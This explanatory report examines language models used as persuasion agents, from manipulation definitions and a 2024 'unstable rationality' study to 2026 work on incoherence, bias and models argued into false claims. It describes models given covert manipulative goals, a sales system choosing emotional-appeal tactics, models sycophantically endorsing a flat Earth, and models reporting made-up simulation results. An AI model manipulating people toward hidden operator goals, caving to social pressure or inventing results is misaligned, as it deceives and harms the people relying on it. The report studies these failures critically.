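# Language models as persuasion agents: unstable reasoning and the case for guardrails

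## What is a persuasion agent, and why was its reasoning called unstable?

A persuasion agent is a language model with the goal of changing what a person believes or does, through conversation or messages. (A language model is a program that learns to write from a very large body of text; ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models.) Researchers have used persuasion agents to talk people out of conspiracy theories and to win over voters, and companies have tried them in sales. The person the agent tries to persuade is the persuadee. The operator, such as a campaign, a company or a research team, deploys the agent and sets its goal, usually in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the persuadee normally never sees.

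Sundaram and Alwar (2024), in *Can a Hallucinating Model help in Reducing Human "Hallucination"?*, argued that language models could make good persuasion agents against misinformation if they had guardrails, or limits on what an agent may say, aim at or do. The "human hallucinations" of the title are beliefs without evidence, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. They wanted guardrails mainly because the model's own reasoning looked sound but failed when the question changed slightly, a flaw they called "unstable rationality". They were much less concerned with dishonest operators or gullible audiences.

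### Rational persuasion and manipulation

What a guardrail should prevent depends on the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, which is much older than language models. Rational persuasion changes a person's belief by giving them reasons and evidence they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgment by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion and manipulation in terms that someone could apply to a model's output. A rationally persuasive output relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.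 The paper treats deception, the planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation, so an agent can manipulate without stating anything false, for instance by playing on someone's emotions.

The same paper acknowledges that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A rational process also doesn't guarantee a good result. Sound reasons may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody present knows the child is allergic to it.

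Philosophers have no agreed definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves something out. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to overlook, so they don't bypass a person's attention, and peer pressure can work without any trick. The working definition above is close to Joel Rudinow's 1978 proposal that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. It still leaves hard cases, such as a surgeon who steers a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate when a 10% fatality rate would be equally true.

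Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that rational persuasion also requires transparent goals. In their experiments, they gave a model a covert goal through its system prompt. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they let it choose its technique but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. By their definition, even the second agent does not persuade rationally, because the participant does not know its goal. The same applies to any agent whose operator hides its goal in a system prompt, even if every sentence it writes is true.

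### How an operator builds one

The simplest persuasion agent is one model with one system prompt. *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani, V and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system, built to sell credit cards, insurance and investments. It ran on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and is now dated, but it is a useful historical example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

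A conversation agent, which Ramani and colleagues also call the sales agent, writes every reply to the customer. Its system prompt for insurance describes it as "friendly and empathetic", limits it to 50 words a turn, and sets the goal of convincing customers to buy. Two other components, which the customer doesn't see, support it. The advisor reads the customer's latest message and labels the emotion in it and the form of resistance, such as counter-arguing, disparaging the source or asking for information. It then picks a tactic from a list of expert-written rules, or has a language model devise one if no rule fits, and passes the tactic to the sales agent. Meanwhile, a retrieval agent searches the company's documents for facts that might help. The sales agent combines the tactic and facts into a reply, and a fact checker compares that reply with the retrieved documents before the customer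 sees it. Ramani and colleagues also list a moderator, but in the configuration they print, the sales agent's advisor setting points to a file called "moderator", so the moderator and the advisor may be the same component.

Some of the printed conversations show how easily such a system crosses from one kind of persuasion to the other. When a customer asked about optional extras on an insurance policy, the advisor labelled the message "information-seeking" and recommended rational persuasion. When another customer found a €94 annual card fee a bit high, it recommended social proof, which means pointing to what other people do. A third made a reasonable request to see a fund's performance over the past five years, but the advisor classed this as disparaging the source and recommended an emotional appeal. The sales agent instead replied with a dry list of risk measures and a suggestion to read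 the prospectus. The fact checker guards against false statements about the product, but Ramani and colleagues describe no comparable check on the tactic.

The customers were also language models, playing 25 invented people, so the sales figures are weak evidence about real buyers. When the simulated customer had no strong emotion, 35% of conversations ended in a decision the team counted as positive, and 4% ended in a purchase.

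### Unstable rationality

An agent of this kind depends on the model at its centre to tell a good reason from a bad one. Sundaram and Alwar approached that ability through doxastic logic, the formal logic of belief. Write $Bp$ for "the reasoner believes the statement $p$". An accurate reasoner believes $p$ only if $p$ is true:

$$\forall p: Bp \to p$$

A consistent reasoner never believes both a statement and its negation:

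$$\neg \exists p: (Bp \land B\neg p)$$

Accuracy is more demanding than consistency. An accurate reasoner believes only true statements, and $p$ and not-$p$ cannot both be true, so every accurate reasoner is consistent. A consistent reasoner can still be inaccurate, since a person can hold many false beliefs that never contradict one another. Sundaram and Alwar think most people are consistent but not accurate, though they offer no data for this. They argue that language models are neither, since a model affirms some statements together with their negations ($\exists p: Bp \land B\neg p$) and affirms some false statements ($\exists p: \neg p \land Bp$).

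For a model, $Bp$ ("the model believes $p$") can only mean that it affirms $p$ when asked. Speaking of a model's beliefs conflates thought with language, which the paper acknowledges as a "philosophical liberty" taken for the sake of the comparison.

The word "unstable" comes from mechanics. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a pencil balanced on its point are both in equilibrium, because the forces on each cancel out. The difference appears after a small push: the marble rolls back and the pencil falls over. Sundaram and Alwar think that a model's good answers resemble the pencil. Ask the question in its usual form and the answer looks rational; insert a "not", or switch to another language, and the appearance collapses. (Logicians already use "unstable reasoner" for something else, namely someone who believes that they believe a thing but does not in fact believe it.)

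The analogy is easy to picture but thin as a theory, and Sundaram and Alwar themselves call the notion informal and in need of more formalism. A physicist can calculate whether an equilibrium is unstable from the potential energy around it. A resting point $x_0$ is unstable if the energy curve bends downwards there, $V''(x_0) < 0$. The analogy has no equivalent of $V$, so it gives no measure of how small a change to a question is, or of how much damage to the answers would count as a fall.

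They also guess at the cause. People wrote the training text, and people contradict each other, so a model that learns from both sides of a dispute may end up affirming both. In symbols, this is $(p \in \mathcal{D}) \land (\neg p \in \mathcal{D}) \to \exists p: Bp \land B\neg p$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. Read strictly, this would make every model inconsistent, because any large collection of human writing contains some statement and its denial. They present it as a hypothesis for others to test. They also speculate that the good answers may be a superficial by-product of efforts to remove bias, or of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly.

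### The test

The evidence came from a questionnaire for people, the *Popular epistemically unwarranted beliefs inventory (PEUBI)*, developed by Huete‐Pérez, Morales‐Vives and colleagues (2022). Its 36 statements measure superstition, traditional religion, and belief in the occult and pseudoscience, extraordinary life forms, and conspiracy theories. The researchers validated it on Spanish adults, and 1,460 people answered a preliminary version. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Most statements express an unwarranted belief ("Some human beings have alien implants"), while others express the sceptical view ("The Loch Ness Monster is just an urban legend").

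Sundaram and Alwar gave the questionnaire to the chat versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, using default settings and the same instructions that people get. They ran it once and compared the scores with the average human answers. To check how stable the results were, they repeated the test with every statement negated, then gave the original questionnaire to ChatGPT in Spanish.

A consistent reasoner that rates "Some human beings have alien implants" at 2, for "disagree", should rate the negated version, "No human beings have alien implants", at 4, for "agree". In general, a score of $r$ should become $6 - r$, so 1 becomes 5 and a neutral 3 stays the same.

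Sundaram and Alwar report that all three models did moderately better than the average person on the original questionnaire, but did not keep performing well once it was changed. "Unstable rationality" refers to this combination. When an item was negated, GPT-4 often switched its answer between 1 and 5, as it should, but sometimes contradicted itself. Gemini gave inconsistent answers that leaned towards the middle of the scale. In Spanish, ChatGPT tended to answer 3.

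### Problems in the data

The printed scores do not bear out the claim that the models beat people. Of the 36 statements, 24 express an unwarranted belief, so a low score is better, and 12 express scepticism, so a high score is better. These are the averages from the main table:

| | People | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 unwarranted beliefs (lower is better) | 2.19 | 2.71 | 2.58 | 4.75 |
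| 12 sceptical statements (higher is better) | 3.77 | 3.83 | 3.08 | 5.00 |
| All 36, with sceptical statements reversed (lower is better) | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.69 | 3.50 |

People did better than every model on the questionnaire as a whole, but Gemini and GPT-3.5 did better than people on the six statements about plots and official cover-ups. On those statements, people averaged 3.20, Gemini 2.33 and GPT-3.5 1.50. This result has some relevance because a debunking agent would mostly argue about conspiracy theories.

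In the main table, GPT-4 has a strangely uniform set of scores, with a 5 for 34 of the 36 statements, including "I believe in vampires" and the claim that blowing out all the candles on a birthday cake makes wishes come true. Perhaps the 5s record something other than agreement, such as how firmly the model gave the sceptical answer. But then its single 1, for the claim that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer, would mean it accepted that theory, and Sundaram and Alwar describe GPT-4 as especially firm against conspiracy theories. If the 5s do mean agreement, the table contains a contradiction even before any statements are negated, because GPT-4 fully agreed both that a medium can contact the dead and that a dead relative cannot possibly communicate with us. That would fit the definition of inconsistency, although it could equally be yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with any statement.

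The appendix, which should contain the main evidence for instability, is harder still to interpret. For each model it has one column of scores for the original statements and one for the negations. One cell is empty. In all 107 complete pairs, the two scores are identical. A pair of 3s is consistent anyway, which accounts for 25 of the pairs. The other 82 have two possible meanings:

- If the numbers are raw answers, the models failed the negation test on every one of those pairs. GPT-4 would have affirmed both the statement and its negation 12 times and rejected both 24 times. (Only the double affirmations break the formal definition of consistency, which does not forbid rejecting both.)
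- If Sundaram and Alwar reverse-coded the negated answers, so that a 4 appears as a 2, identical scores mean perfect consistency, and the experiment refutes their conclusion.

They do not say which coding they used, and neither reading fits their description of GPT-4 as a model that mostly flips its answers but sometimes contradicts itself.

The appendix columns for the original statements should repeat the main table, but most of their scores differ. Gemini's scores match on 8 of 36 statements, GPT-4's on 10 of 36, and GPT-3.5's on 14 of the 35 with a score. This is probably a copying error, with the negated scores pasted into both columns. On that assumption, comparing the main table with the appendix shows that GPT-4 flipped its answer correctly on 25 statements and fully agreed with both versions on 10, which closely matches what Sundaram and Alwar describe. Ten contradictions in 36 would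 be real evidence of instability. But this is a reconstruction, and the mismatched columns could instead come from a second run of the original questionnaire. In that case, GPT-4 went from 5 to 1 on 24 statements without any negation, so its answers would be even less stable than Sundaram and Alwar claimed, and negation would not be the cause.

The Spanish test is weaker evidence than it first appears. The English scores printed beside the Spanish ones are identical to GPT-3.5's in the main table, so "ChatGPT" here was almost certainly GPT-3.5. Its neutral answers rose only from 20 to 23. On four of the six conspiracy statements, including the one about US government foreknowledge of the September 11 attacks, the model disagreed in English but was neutral in Spanish. It did better in Spanish on some sceptical statements, and its agreement that humans are not the result of an alien experiment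 rose from 1 to 4. The transcription is unreliable here too, since one table gives the Spanish answer on dragons and unicorns existing only in fantasy as 1, while another gives it as "fully agree". Sundaram and Alwar classify this as a test of low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text to train on, but Spanish is one of the most widely written languages in the world.

Even if the tables had no errors, each question was run only once. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Without repeated runs to show how often that happens, a changed answer can't be attributed to a negation or a translation. Some of the items also suit a language model poorly. "I say fingers crossed or I directly cross my fingers to bring me luck" asks about a physical habit, which a model can't have, and an answer of 3 to "I believe in God" may reflect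 tact more than doubt. Later researchers have tested consistency with better controls and much newer models. Sundaram and Alwar's data can support little more than a suspicion that the models of early 2024 reasoned unstably.

### The persuasion prototype

Sundaram and Alwar argued that because the model's reasoning is unstable, its use as a persuasion agent "must also be accompanied by enough guard rails". They illustrated this use with a prototype based on two psychological theories.

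Leon Festinger's cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel discomfort when they hold a belief despite conflicting evidence, and that this discomfort pushes them to resolve the conflict. A persuader who brings up the right evidence can create that discomfort and offer a change of belief as a way to relieve it. But the person can also relieve it by dismissing the evidence or the persuader.

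The paper uses the elaboration likelihood model, from work by John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and colleagues, which describes two ways people change their minds. "Elaboration" is the amount of thinking someone does about a message. On the central route, a person thinks through the arguments and evidence. On the peripheral route, the person relies on shortcuts, such as what most people think, a familiar brand or a celebrity's endorsement. The central route is close to rational persuasion. Manipulation is most likely to succeed on the peripheral route, though deferring to a real expert, which is also a shortcut, is often sensible.

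For the prototype, the researchers asked GPT-4 how to convince someone who believes that the world's most powerful people plotted to cause the economic crisis, and asked for a sample dialogue. GPT-4 wrote both parts. In the dissonance version, the persuader grants that inequality is a serious problem, then points out that subprime mortgages hurt wealthy investors too and that the rich generally do well out of a stable economy, both of which fit poorly with a plot. By the fourth reply, the imaginary believer is eager to learn about other causes. In the elaboration likelihood version, the persuader first takes the central route by citing decades of economic research, then the peripheral route by mentioning the expertise of economic leaders and the awards they have received for preventing downturns. The believer finds this a good point, though a real one might well dismiss the awards as ones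 the plotters gave each other.

Sundaram and Alwar were struck that GPT-4 could apply both theories without any explanation of them in the prompt. They also admitted that the imaginary believer gave in more readily than a human might. They do not mention that the belief GPT-4 argued against so fluently is the first statement in the questionnaire, which GPT-4 had rated 3, neither agree nor disagree. Its arguments followed the instruction in the prompt, and its own rating had no visible effect on them. GPT-4 would presumably have argued the other side if asked, but they did not test this.

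They called for guardrails in the form of several rounds of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), prompt engineering (rewriting the instructions until the model behaves as intended) and human review of what the agent does. Elsewhere they suggested giving models common unwarranted beliefs together with the arguments against them. They didn't specify what reviewers should look for or when to step in, and they tried none of these measures.

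Sundaram and Alwar also did not test the agent on people. As a next step, they proposed checking whether people score better on the questionnaire after talking with the agent, and other researchers soon began their own trials. Sundaram and Alwar may still have been right that a model with unstable reasoning should not be persuading anyone without guardrails. But that conclusion needs better evidence than single runs, inconsistent tables and a dialogue in which the model played both parts.

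## Is the reasoning of current models still unstable?

Yes, language models tested in 2026 still give answers that cannot all be right, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. The size of the problem varies widely between models, and sometimes between two ways of questioning the same model. The better studies repeat their questions to separate the effect of rewording from chance, which Sundaram and Alwar could not do with single runs.

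### A statement and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran a close successor to the 2024 negation test. They took 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each text, they asked a model whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, giving 480 pairs of questions. In a coherent pair, the probabilities of the two "yes" answers add to one.

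The team tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with its reasoning mode switched off. When they read the probabilities off the first word of its answer, the sum for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.29 on average, and the model leaned towards "no" on both in 196 of the 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average difference fell to 0.12. It rejected both statements in only 10 pairs, though it accepted both in 47. So a good part of this instability came from how the team extracted the answer.

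Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.064, but that is still about five times what random variation between repeats would produce. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-5 handled such pairs almost perfectly. The strongest models may now handle a plain "not" correctly, though Li and colleagues did not test GPT-5 themselves.

### Dutch books

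Probabilities can also be inconsistent in ways that are harder to spot than a double "no". The standard way to show this is with a Dutch book, a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 in one chat and gives its negation 0.55 in another. We can treat each probability as the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1.00 if the statement is true.

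1. A bettor sells the model a ticket on the claim for 0.60.
2. The bettor sells it a ticket on the negation for 0.55, so the model has now paid 1.15.
3. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so exactly one ticket pays out, and the model gets 1.00 back.
4. The model has lost 0.15, and the bettor never needed to know whether the claim was true.

If the two probabilities add up to less than one, the bettor buys both tickets instead. Qwen3.8-27B's first-word answers assigned an average probability of 0.11 to "this sentence follows from that one" and 0.42 to its negation. At those prices, the two tickets together would cost 0.53 and return 1.00.

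The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from a Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. Like consistency, coherence does not guarantee truth. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is still coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a test. They showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next return was to fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. That makes 14 events, and they asked about each in a separate session. Because they knew how the events overlap, they could use a linear program (a standard method for finding the best choice under constraints) to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

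$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model states for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over outcomes and gives the bettor's worst result for a given set of bets. The maximum is over bets and gives the best result the bettor can guarantee. Total stakes cannot exceed one, so the two-ticket example scores 0.075, half of 0.15. The score also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. In the example, moving each by 0.075, to 0.525 and 0.475, would make them coherent.

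In one of the worse published cases, a model gave two neighbouring ranges for a stock probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. A bettor who buys bets on the two narrow ranges and sells one on the combined range makes about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This hundredfold range makes it misleading to treat all language models as equally unstable. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

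Irrelevant details could raise incoherence by an order of magnitude. The researchers added a short note from the user to the question, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence came from a self-confessed novice's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from an expression of optimism. Optimism might conceivably carry some information about a stock, but the probabilities should still add up. Persuadees often talk about themselves, so a persuasion agent would encounter many such remarks.

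The researchers tested the notes only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, so nobody yet knows how much the notes would affect the others. The notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold, from 0.002 to about 0.02, which is still a tenth of Mistral Small 3.2's ordinary level. Chance explains little of the model's ordinary incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across five repeats.

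Incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about future political, economic and social events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B against three rules of probability. When each question had its own chat, they could make a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

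This means that a person being persuaded may rarely catch the agent contradicting itself within one conversation, but an operator running thousands of conversations could still be telling different people things that cannot all be true.

### Biases that extra thinking did not remove

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether writing out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do, makes a model's judgments steadier. It used 30 short management scenarios covering six well-known human biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature added, such as an arbitrary number. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered on a fixed scale, over 12,350 calls. The bias score is the average shift between the two versions as a fraction of the scale. It is positive if the model's answers shifted the way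 people's do and negative if they shifted the other way.

The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.299 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning and 0.243 without, and 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning version was slightly more biased in all four families, but the pooled difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157).

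The six biases behaved very differently:

| Bias | What sways the answer in people | Mean score | Reliable across scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | an irrelevant number | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | wording the same choice as a gain or a loss | −0.336 | Yes, but reversed |
| Loss aversion | losses weighing more than equal gains | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation | a view they already hold | −0.139 | No |
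| Escalation of commitment | past investment in a failing plan | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | No |

Only anchoring ran in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models, which fits the trouble GPT-OSS-120B had with a phone battery at 70%. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation ran against the human direction in all seven, but with five scenarios per bias, only the framing result is statistically solid. A negative score still means that something irrelevant changed the answer. Loss aversion may be an exception, because Kraishan notes that someone maximising expected value would show the same reversal on these choices, which is hard to call irrational.

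The study is weaker evidence about long deliberation than its title suggests. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of thinking, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limit, and even they averaged no more than about 3,400 on any scenario. A model that thinks for much longer might do better. Telling the models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

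### Moore's paradox

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942. In doxastic logic, the sentence is written $p \land \neg Bp$. It does not violate the definition of consistency, because the speaker need not believe both $p$ and its negation. The sentence is absurd when asserted, though not when merely read off a worksheet, because people who sincerely say that it is raining present themselves as believing it.

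A persuasion agent has to work out what a persuadee believes from what they say. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in eleven open-weight models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and in Claude Haiku 5.5. They built sentences around 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked the models whether it made sense for an imaginary speaker, Robin, to say each sentence.

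On the surface, the models did well. All but Haiku with reasoning ranked the Moorean sentence between an ordinary sentence and an outright contradiction, as people do. They also accepted the Moorean sentence more when Robin was only reading aloud, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence.

The inconsistency appeared when the team asked about the same situation in two ways. Suppose Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks so alarming that she believes it isn't. When asked what Robin might say, most of the models ruled out the Moorean sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" and had her say that the skywalk is not safe. When asked who might say the Moorean sentence, the same models picked someone in Robin's position.

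Without reasoning, the model families accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they had themselves ruled out, and with reasoning this rose to between 27% and 58%. When the models judged the sentence without any context, they applied a rule and then rejected the sentence in 70% of their reasoning chains. For example, they named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief. They almost never rejected the sentence on any other ground, and they never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. This is at most suggestive of why acceptance rose, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

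Most of these models are small, and they were judging a third person's sentences, so the experiment can't show whether a frontier model asserts things it would deny if asked directly. It also used only English, as did Li and colleagues and Andrews and Sarkar, so none of them tested whether a model contradicts itself across languages. The evidence on that point comes from older work, published in 2024 and cited in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), in which models' moral reasoning changed with the language of the question.

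### Irrationality as a separate problem from bad values

Sundaram and Alwar worried about agents with good aims and poor reasoning. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, tried to measure that combination. They define "rational value risk" as the gap between the value of an ideally rational answer $y^\circ$ and the value of the answer $y$ that the model actually gives, averaged over many questions:

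$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}[U(y^\circ)] - \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

$U$ scores an answer from 0 to 1 according to the values the model should serve. In principle, a model with exactly the right values could still have a large gap.

The idea is sound, but the experiments don't isolate irrationality. In mathematics and programming the ideal answer always scores 1, so the gap is the error rate. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 0.042 on a set of school mathematics problems means it got 4.2% of them wrong, which might reflect irrationality or inability. Open-ended conversation has no correct answers, so Qian and He used the replies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the ideal. When Qwen2.5-72B was also the judge, it scored −0.002 on one such test, slightly better than a perfectly rational model's score of 0.

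They also report a gap of 0.431 for GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics. Their listed settings capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut many solutions short, so this figure is a poor guide to the model's ability.

Their voting experiments are more useful. They had small models answer each problem several times and took the most common answer. On one mathematics benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 45% with two votes to 21% with 32. The model could often find the right answer but did not do so reliably. This is close to what Sundaram and Alwar meant by instability, though Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024.

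### Why mathematics is different

In 2026, language models also proved new mathematical theorems, and the proofs were confirmed by proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Models can reason this well and still give probabilities that don't add up, because proving a theorem and keeping probabilities consistent have different requirements.

A mathematician can run a model many times and keep only the proofs that a checker accepts. If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of success, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - q)^n$, which is over 99% when $q$ is 1% and $n$ is 500. A model can therefore be unreliable on any single attempt and still produce a flawless proof. However, a persuasion agent usually gets one attempt at each reply, and no program can certify its opinion on whether a government covered something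 up, so the persuadee sees the reply unchecked.

Checkable answers also make better training material. Developers can reward a model automatically for a correct solution, but they have no answer key for most claims that people argue about. And scoring each answer separately does not reward a model for answering related questions consistently.

Filbry and colleagues found evidence on both sides of this question in the same study. They invented a fictional science in which a model had to identify a protein from test results, and they stated every relevant probability in the prompt. The models updated their probabilities badly without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B matched an ideal calculator throughout when it used reasoning. However, it was also one of the three models they had tested for incoherence across separate chats.

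They then made the problem too complex to solve with a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a computer simulation, but models in this position that had no way to run one sometimes reported made-up results. Once Gemini could run code, it came close to the ideal again.

However, a model's forecasts for 2030 can be checked for contradictions before anyone knows whether they are correct. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training signal, though they have not trained a model this way. This profit can be calculated without knowing the outcomes of the forecasts.

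### What causes the inconsistency?

The best-supported cause of contradictions is that a model answering in one chat usually has no access to its answers in another. Two teams put related questions in the same chat, and contradictions became much rarer. Missing context cannot be the whole explanation, because some contradictions remained within a single chat, and a model with perfectly stable estimates would be consistent without access to its earlier answers.

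Song and colleagues attribute cognitive biases in language models to training data, architecture and human feedback. The data explanation resembles Sundaram and Alwar's guess that models learn contradictions from people who contradict each other. It fits anchoring well, since models and people err in the same direction, but it fits the other biases poorly. Kraishan found four biases that were the reverse of the human bias in every model, which should not happen if models merely copied human habits. Theories of human judgment also predict that people will find "either A or B" more probable than "not C" when the two mean the same thing, but Li and colleagues found that both Jev and Qwen3.8-27B rated it less probable. Training data probably matters, but something later in training must change what the model learned from it.

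The architectural explanation is narrower. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, which could make the order of information matter more than it should. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models by swapping the order of two options. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. The architecture could explain these results, but so could training. The architecture also does little to explain contradictions between separate chats that each contain a single question.

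Human feedback could add biases because the people who rate a model's answers have their own. Kraishan suggests that it might also overcorrect, pushing a model past neutrality into the opposite bias, but offers this only as an interpretation. The closest to a direct comparison is Qian and He's test of the open-weight model Tülu-3-8B at successive stages of its training. Its error rate on school mathematics fell from 41% to 14% after it trained on preferred and rejected answers, a method closely related to human feedback. That counts against the idea that such training harms reasoning in general, but error rates don't measure coherence. Running the Dutch book test on the same stages would show whether this kind of training makes a model's answers more or less coherent.

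## Can a persuasion agent be argued out of its own position?

A persuasion agent can be argued out of its position, at least when it has not been instructed to hold it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers talked language models out of correct answers in history, medicine and even arithmetic, though some newer models were much harder to sway than older ones. Most of the contradictions described so far appeared between separate chats, but here the persuadee causes them within a single conversation.

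The problem is most serious when an operator uses the agent to correct a false belief. Someone who has believed for years that NASA faked the Moon landings has probably collected many arguments for that view and may enjoy using them. If the agent gives in, that person keeps the belief and can now cite the agent's agreement as support.

### Beliefs a model should protect

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that a model would keep even when it could not answer an argument against them. People seem to have such beliefs. For example, someone who can't find the flaw in a proof that motion is impossible still believes that things move. Ludwig Wittgenstein called certainties like "I have hands" hinge propositions, because we take them for granted when we inquire into anything else. W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web, in which giving up a central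 one forces many changes elsewhere. A person can also be certain of a belief that isn't central, such as what they had for breakfast, since very little depends on it.

The team chose five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. Each model began by rejecting the statement. The researchers then kept up the pressure for as many as 20 turns, using four types of challenge:

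- Epistemic challenges told the model that it only repeats its training data and has no way to check it.
- Relational challenges made agreement a condition of friendship or trust.
- Concession exploitation turned the model's earlier admissions against it.
- Meta-argumentative challenges criticised how the model was arguing and ignored what it said.

None of the challenges offered evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. A model capitulated if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment about the true one. Admitting some uncertainty while still affirming the true statement did not count.

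Relational pressure was enough to make all eight models in the October 2025 round give up their positions, typically within three to eight turns. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described life on a flat Earth, with a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment on eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some of these rejected the appeals to friendship, identified the contradiction the user was trying to create, and kept their answer even when the user threatened to leave. Others did not, and DeepSeek's newer reasoning model still declared the Earth flat after an appeal to be vulnerable. The researchers eventually got every model to abandon its position. The resistant ones typically conceded that their confidence was only a product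 of training, accepted that this applied to the claim being debated, and then withdrew the claim. With the most resistant, the researchers had to point out the model's own debating habits before it changed its answer.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the newer models argue better, but that their positions still rest only on argument. The models held their position while they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they ran out. The newer models may have resisted longer because of training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both report working on this, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of other differences between the models.

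The sceptical argument that worked on the newer models is also a bad one. If a model can't trust anything it learned in training, it has no better reason to trust a stranger's word that the Earth is flat. At most, the argument supports suspending judgment about everything, so a model that endorses the false claim makes a further mistake. The study counts endorsing the claim and suspending judgment as the same outcome and does not report how often each happened.

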